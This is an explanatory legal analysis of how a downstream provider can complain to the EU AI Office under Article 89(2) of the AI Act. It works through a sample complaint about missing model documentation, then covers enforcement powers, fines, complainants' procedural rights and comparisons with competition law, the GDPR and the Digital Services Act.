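> We sell a contract-review tool in Germany and Spain that runs on Model X, which we access through the provider's API. The provider's documentation gives a maximum input length but does not explain how reliable the model is near that length. In our tests on 60 invented leases of more than 80 pages, the model used the wrong meaning of a defined term in 19. On 1 September 2026 we asked the provider's published contact point whether it knew of this weakness and what document lengths it had tested. We sent a reminder on 16 September and had received no reply by 5 October. The contract, documentation, test results and emails are attached. We consider that the provider has infringed Article 53(1)(b)(i), because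 without this information we cannot understand a limitation that determines which documents our tool can safely review. The provider has also missed the 14-day limit in Measure 1.2 of the Code.

The AI Office could check most of this by comparing the documentation with the unanswered request, without running the model. The firm can use the test results to show that the question matters, and it does not need to prove why the model fails.

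The complaint still has a weakness, because the supplier may reply that it has never tested long leases, and Article 53(1)(b) does not clearly oblige it to test a model for every customer's purpose. But "we have not tested documents of this length" would have been a useful answer, and it is hard to see what trade secret it would reveal. The case would be simpler if the documentation had omitted the maximum input length, because Annex XII expressly requires that information.

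If the supplier had not signed the Code, the firm would have to drop the last sentence of its complaint. The duty in Article 53 would be the same, but the firm would have to argue that the supplier had failed to make the information available by not replying for five weeks. It would be wise to send another reminder before complaining. The supplier might also not have published a contact point for such requests, in which case the firm could name the supplier's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one. The same would apply if the supplier had signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

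If the model were open-source, the firm would first have to show that the exemption for open-source models does not apply. It could argue that the licence restricts commercial use, that the model has systemic risk, or that the developer has published nothing about the model's limitations. The last argument suits this case best, because the firm is complaining about that missing information. If the developer had published a frank account of how the model handles long documents, the complaint would fail, but the firm would already have much of the information it wanted.

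If the supplier had released the model in the EU before August 2025, the complaint would be premature until 2 August 2027. A signatory's customer may be able to check the EU release date in the Model Documentation Form. An update in 2026 would not necessarily bring the deadline forward, because the European Commission applies the later date to an older model throughout its lifecycle. The firm could still ask its question, keep the emails, and ask whether the supplier has a newer model whose documentation is already due.

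## What can follow from a complaint

Once the contract-review firm has filed its complaint, the AI Office decides whether to pursue it. Under Recital 162, as published by the European Commission, the Office can also investigate on its own initiative.

Most of the powers it can use are in the AI Act itself. The detailed rules on evaluations and fines are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the Procedural Regulation). Together they allow these steps:

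| Step | Legal basis | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the complaint is eligible | Article 89(2) and the Commission's complaints page | No |
| Structured dialogue with the supplier | Articles 91(2), 92(7) and 93(2) | Yes |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | Yes, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board first |
| Request for corrective measures | Article 93(1) | Yes |
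| Binding commitments | Article 93(3) | Yes, and only for models with systemic risk |
| Opening of proceedings | Procedural Regulation, Article 5 | Yes |
| Preliminary findings and the supplier's reply | Article 101(2) | Not if the Commission wants to impose a fine |
| Fine | Article 101(1) | Yes |
| Decision closing the proceedings | Procedural Regulation, Article 6 | Not if the Commission finds no grounds for a fine |

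### Before proceedings open

The AI Office will probably start by talking to the supplier. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. This concerns the most advanced models, but the Act allows a structured dialogue with any model provider. In the contract-review case, an official might ask the supplier why nobody answered the firm's questions about long leases. If the supplier then answered the questions, the firm would have what it wanted and the AI Office would have little reason to continue.

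If the dialogue fails, the Commission can send a request for information. Besides the documentation, it could ask for any tests on long documents and the supplier's correspondence with the firm. Under Article 91, the request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The supplier's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the supplier remains responsible for any errors they make.

Evaluating the model would make more sense if a complaint alleged that a provider had overlooked a dangerous capability in its model. The Procedural Regulation allows the same access for this purpose as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, who must declare their interests.

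CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to a power in the draft that lets the Commission make providers switch off logs of the Commission's tests, arguing that providers need those logs for security. The Commission kept the power but limited it in the final text to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

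If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to request measures that reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that the provider withdraw or recall the model. A downstream provider therefore has reason to think carefully before complaining about a serious safety problem, since its own product may stop working if the model leaves the market.

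Under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering commitments. But commitments under Article 93 must address a systemic risk at EU level, so a provider could not use this procedure to settle a complaint about missing documentation, though it could still informally promise to provide the documentation.

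In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models and that an implementing regulation cannot create one. A provider that receives such an order may well argue the same in court.

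### Proceedings and fines

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Before imposing one, it must send the model's provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can be no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The draft allowed only 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore EUR 15 million for providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and EUR 600 million for one with a turnover of EUR 20 billion.

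Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that do not comply with information requests or refuse access for an evaluation. Article 101 contains no such limit. He may have taken the figures from Article 99, which uses them for incorrect information given to national authorities. Under Article 101, the bigger supplier risks EUR 600 million for misleading the Commission, rather than the EUR 200 million his figures imply.

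These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A few unanswered emails about leases would not justify a fine close to EUR 600 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the complainant receives none of the money.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft specified when the Commission could impose them on model providers or how high they could be. The final regulation doesn't either. Such payments would be an appropriate response to a model provider that keeps refusing to supply documentation, but for now their legal basis looks weak.

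The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement is continuing, this period starts when the infringement ends. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. The limit therefore puts little pressure on the Commission to deal with a complaint quickly.

### What the complainant is entitled to

The Procedural Regulation mentions complainants only once. Under Article 6(1), if the Commission opened proceedings following a complaint by a downstream provider and wants to close them without a fine, it must first let the complainant express its views. The article does not specify how long the complainant has to respond, what documents it can see or whether the Commission must answer its arguments.

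The word "following" could also deny some complainants the right to comment. If the AI Office was already investigating the supplier when the complaint arrived, the Commission could say that it had opened the proceedings for other reasons. In any case, complainants have no right to comment on the supplier's commitments or the size of a fine.

If the Commission never opens proceedings, the complainant has almost no procedural rights under either text. Neither sets a deadline for dealing with a complaint, requires the Commission to give reasons for rejecting it, or provides for a hearing. On its page about the complaints channel, the Commission promises to notify complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit, but not to tell them what it decides about an eligible complaint.

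This gap matters more than the right in Article 6(1), because the AI Office prefers dialogue and will probably resolve or drop most complaints before proceedings open. If the contract-review firm heard nothing for two years, the Commission would not have broken any specific rule in the Act or the Procedural Regulation. The firm could still rely on the general right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes the right to have one's affairs handled within a reasonable time.

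### What the supplier can see

Once the supplier has received the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file. It gets all the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. In principle, its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, but they cannot pass the documents on to the supplier. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from them if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's importance for the defence.

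The complainant has no corresponding right to see the file. Under Article 9(2), anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents agrees that it may grant access to them. The Commission can ask the complainant to mark what is confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the complainant does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the complainant has one week to object before disclosure. It is therefore safer for a small firm to prepare a redacted version when it files, because it may not have time later.

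It is less clear whether the complainant's name counts as confidential. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to protect complainants' identities by default and to disclose them only after a reasoned decision, but the final regulation contains no such rule. A complainant could argue that its name is "other confidential information". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004), on competition cases, uses this term for information whose disclosure would significantly harm a company or person. The argument seems reasonable, at least where the complainant depends heavily on the supplier.

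Removing the name may not help much, however, because the contract-review firm's best evidence is its emails to the supplier.

The Future of Life Institute warns that a supplier could retaliate by giving the complainant worse access to the model, charging it more or ending the service. Neither Article 89 nor the Procedural Regulation prohibits this. Other laws might, for example if the supplier dominates its market or the contract restricts termination, but a small firm could lose its customers before a court decided. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for ten years after closing the file, which could be longer than the business relationship lasts. The safest time to complain is probably after the firm has tested a second supplier's model.

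### Complaints under other EU laws

Complainants have much stronger rights in EU competition law, where the Commission is also the enforcer. Under Regulation 773/2004, a complainant must show a legitimate interest and complete a standard form. If the Commission sees insufficient grounds to act, it must:

- give the complainant its reasons and time to reply in writing;
- on request, give it access to the documents behind the provisional assessment, except for confidential information;
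- reject the complaint by formal decision if the reply does not change its mind.

If the Commission pursues the case, the complainant receives a non-confidential copy of the objections and can comment on them. It may also be allowed to speak at the hearing.

*Abolishing Formal Complaints?* (Brook, Cseres and Van Rompuy, 2023) explains that the EU courts developed many of these rights. In *Automec II*, the General Court held that the Commission must examine each complaint carefully but does not have to investigate it fully. It may set priorities, as long as it gives precise reasons for rejecting a complaint. In *Guérin*, the Court of Justice held that a complainant is entitled to a definitive decision within a reasonable time. The Commission also set itself an indicative limit of four months to tell complainants what it plans to do.

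These rights may change. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to propose a reform of the underlying competition regulation in the third quarter of 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to complain to a national authority about the use of their personal data. Under Article 77, the authority must inform them of the progress and outcome. If it does not handle the complaint, or does not update them for three months, they can go to court under Article 78.

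The Digital Services Act is closer to Article 89(2), but it gives complainants more rights. Under its Article 53, users of an online service can complain to the national coordinator in their country. Both sides have the right to be heard and to receive appropriate information about the status of the complaint, in accordance with national law. Because these rights apply before national authorities, they are only a limited guide to what the Commission should owe a complainant.

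If the contract-review firm filed its complaint on 6 October 2026, a three-month rule like the GDPR's would entitle it to an update by early January 2027, and the competition-law target would give it an indication by early February. Article 89(2) sets no deadline for a response. The GDPR may be stricter because its complainants are defending a personal right, whereas the AI Act treats downstream providers mainly as sources of information. Competition law also relies on complainants for information, yet it gives them a reasoned answer.

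### Courts, the Ombudsman and contracts

The firm could try to sue the Commission for failing to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and wait two months. It would also need to show that the Commission owed it a decision, but the AI Act does not clearly require one.

The courts could extend the reasoning in *Guérin* to Article 89(2), but the complainant in *Guérin* had more developed procedural rights. The Court of Justice took a stricter view in *Commission v T-Mobile Austria* (2005). A company had complained that Austria was breaching the competition rules on public undertakings, and the Court held that the company could not challenge the Commission's refusal to act. A downstream provider's chances in court therefore look poor.

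The firm would have a better case if the Commission opened proceedings because of its complaint and then closed them without hearing it. That would breach Article 6(1), and the firm could ask the General Court to annul the closing decision. It would still have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, because the decision would probably be addressed to the supplier. Even if the firm won, the Commission could hear the firm and then close the case again.

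The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, is a cheaper option. Companies with a registered office in the EU can complain to the Ombudsman about unreasonable delay or a failure to reply, after raising the problem with the Commission. The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to investigate the supplier, but an inquiry might at least produce an explanation.

Of these routes, only a contract claim could get the firm money from the supplier. If the supplier promised in the contract to provide the documentation that Article 53 requires, or to comply with applicable law, the firm can sue for breach without waiting for the AI Office. But many suppliers' standard terms limit their liability, so a small customer may recover little. The firm would do better to negotiate a right to the documentation, and protection against termination for complaining, before it signs.

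### Should complainants have more rights?

CCIA Europe opposed even the limited right in Article 6(1). It argued that the Commission should have discretion to close proceedings based on the evidence it has. In 2023, Olivier Guersent, then head of the Commission's competition department, made a broader case against formal complaints. According to Brook and colleagues, he said that rejecting complaints by decision was a "long and painful process" that took up a sizable share of resources, and that most complainants got no answer in the end.

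This argument has some merit for the AI Office, which has a small staff and would have to take people off investigations to write rejection decisions. Writing them was a real burden in competition law, where rejections made up more than half of the Commission's formal decisions in the decade before the 2004 reform.

Brook and colleagues reply that complainants know how markets work from day to day and that the prospect of complaints deters infringements. They also argue that having to explain a rejection makes the Commission more accountable for its priorities. The Future of Life Institute supported Article 6(1) because downstream providers bear the costs of unsafe or non-compliant models but have little commercial leverage over their suppliers. It also wanted affected companies and independent researchers to be able to submit evidence during proceedings.

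The case for full competition-law rights seems weak while the AI Office is so small. But Guersent objects to lengthy formal decisions, and that objection does not justify leaving a complainant without any answer. The AI Office could send a complainant a short letter within four months, explaining whether it will pursue the complaint and why. This would take little work and would make companies more willing to complain. Protecting complainants' names by default would also take little work.

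The Commission can also consider this kind of protection in its draft procedural rules for AI systems. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommended stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. Those rules would not cover complaints about models under Article 89(2), but they could set a precedent.

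### Complaints so far

No complaint under Article 89(2), or case resulting from one, appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. The AI Office may have received some without this becoming public, because it treats complaints as confidential and complainants have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents involving their models, and no public reporting links the proceedings to a downstream provider's complaint. If the Commission opened those proceedings on its own initiative and later closed them, Article 6(1) would not give the companies' customers a right to comment.
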